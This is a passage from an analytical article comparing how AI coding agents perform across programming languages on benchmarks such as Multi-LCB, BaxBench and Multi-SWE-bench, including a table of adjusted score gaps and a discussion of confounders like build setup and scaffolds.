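Contest problems don't require an agent to search a large codebase, install dependencies or wait for slow builds. Wu and colleagues even supplied working build configurations for OCaml and Rust. A language could therefore be easy for agents in a one-file program but difficult in a repository with hundreds of files.

Which tests the agent can see also matters. An agent fixing an issue can usually compile its code and run the project's existing tests, but it can't see the new tests that decide whether it succeeds. This puts it somewhere between the one blind attempt in *Multi-LCB* and the fully visible tests in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

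High scores also leave little room for a gap. GPT-5.5 solved between 97% and 100% of the problems in all four languages, so we can't use those results to rank its skill in them. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) found that six agents' scores varied several times as much in four deliberately obscure languages as their combined scores did on three mainstream coding benchmarks.

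The same problem can be slightly harder in one language than in another for reasons unrelated to writing code. *Multi-LCB* allowed every program six seconds per test, so a correct algorithm could pass in C++ and time out in a slower language.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is one of a few designs that come closer to real software. It specifies 28 web services and has models build each one in 14 frameworks across six languages. The tests send requests to the finished service, so they work for any language. OpenAI's o1 did better in frameworks for popular languages such as Python and JavaScript than in Rust or PHP. But PHP, Ruby and Rust each have only one framework in the benchmark, and the PHP and Ruby ones require several files, so the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the framework.

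*RepoMod-Bench* (2026) has agents translate whole repositories into another language, then tests the results through their external interfaces. Because the agents work from the original code, the score measures translation rather than issue fixing. But researchers could plant the same bug in both versions of a successfully translated project. No published study appears to have done this yet.

### Reading a disagreement with an adjusted gap

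The table compares adjusted gaps from *Multi-SWE-bench* with gaps on identical problems from *Multi-LCB*. The adjusted gaps are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in MopenHands, standardized by fix time, and each range covers the results for Python's mix of tasks and the language's own mix. The other columns show how far the three strongest models in *Multi-LCB* fell below their Python scores. Negative numbers mean a model did better than in Python.

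| Language | Adjusted gap on repository tasks (approximate points) | GPT-OSS-120B, same problems | Qwen3-235B, same problems | DeepSeek-R1, same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 19 to 21 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| C++ | 25 to 32 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.7 |
| JavaScript | 18 to 36 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Rust | 30 to 36 | 0.6 | 26.3 | 3.2 |
| Go | 36 to 43 | 1.2 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| TypeScript | 42 to 50 | 0.8 | 11.5 | 7.4 |

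The comparison is rough because *Multi-LCB* didn't test Claude. Still, the adjusted gaps are far larger than almost all the same-problem gaps, so they probably mostly measure something other than the ability to write short programs in each language.

Leftover difficulty is more likely to explain a gap that changes with the choice of projects, shrinks under a better difficulty measure, or comes from code that builds but misses the required behavior. Rust's lead of 27 to 31 points over Go in SWE-bench Multilingual seems to be such a gap. On identical problems in *Multi-LCB*, Rust beat Go for 12 of the 24 configurations and lost for the other 12, with an average difference of about 0.1 points. In SWE-rebench V2, which draws on many more projects, Rust's average lead was only 8 points. Build problems are also unlikely to explain the gap, since Go was the easiest language for agents to set up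 in *Multi-Docker-Eval*.

If a language itself makes repository-level tasks harder for agents, the gap should recur across many unrelated projects. More of the failures should involve compilers, dependencies or build tools, and the gap should narrow when agents get a working build and more turns. Java and C++ are more likely than Go to show this effect. The strongest models wrote short programs as well in Java and C++ as in Python, but agents in *Multi-Docker-Eval* had far more trouble setting up environments for those two languages than for Python. However, *Multi-SWE-bench* used a different scaffold for Python than for the other languages, which could also explain the gap. Rerunning all the languages in one scaffold, with working builds and generous limits, would help separate these causes.

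The adjusted gap can also be smaller than the gap on identical problems. If an agent trails by 25 points in Go on identical problems but by only 5 after adjustment on repository tasks, the adjustment may have overestimated the difficulty of Go tasks because their patches are long. Removing patch length from the regression would test this. If the gap stayed small, the Go tasks might be easier in ways the covariates miss, or the existing code might help the agent by giving it Go examples to follow.
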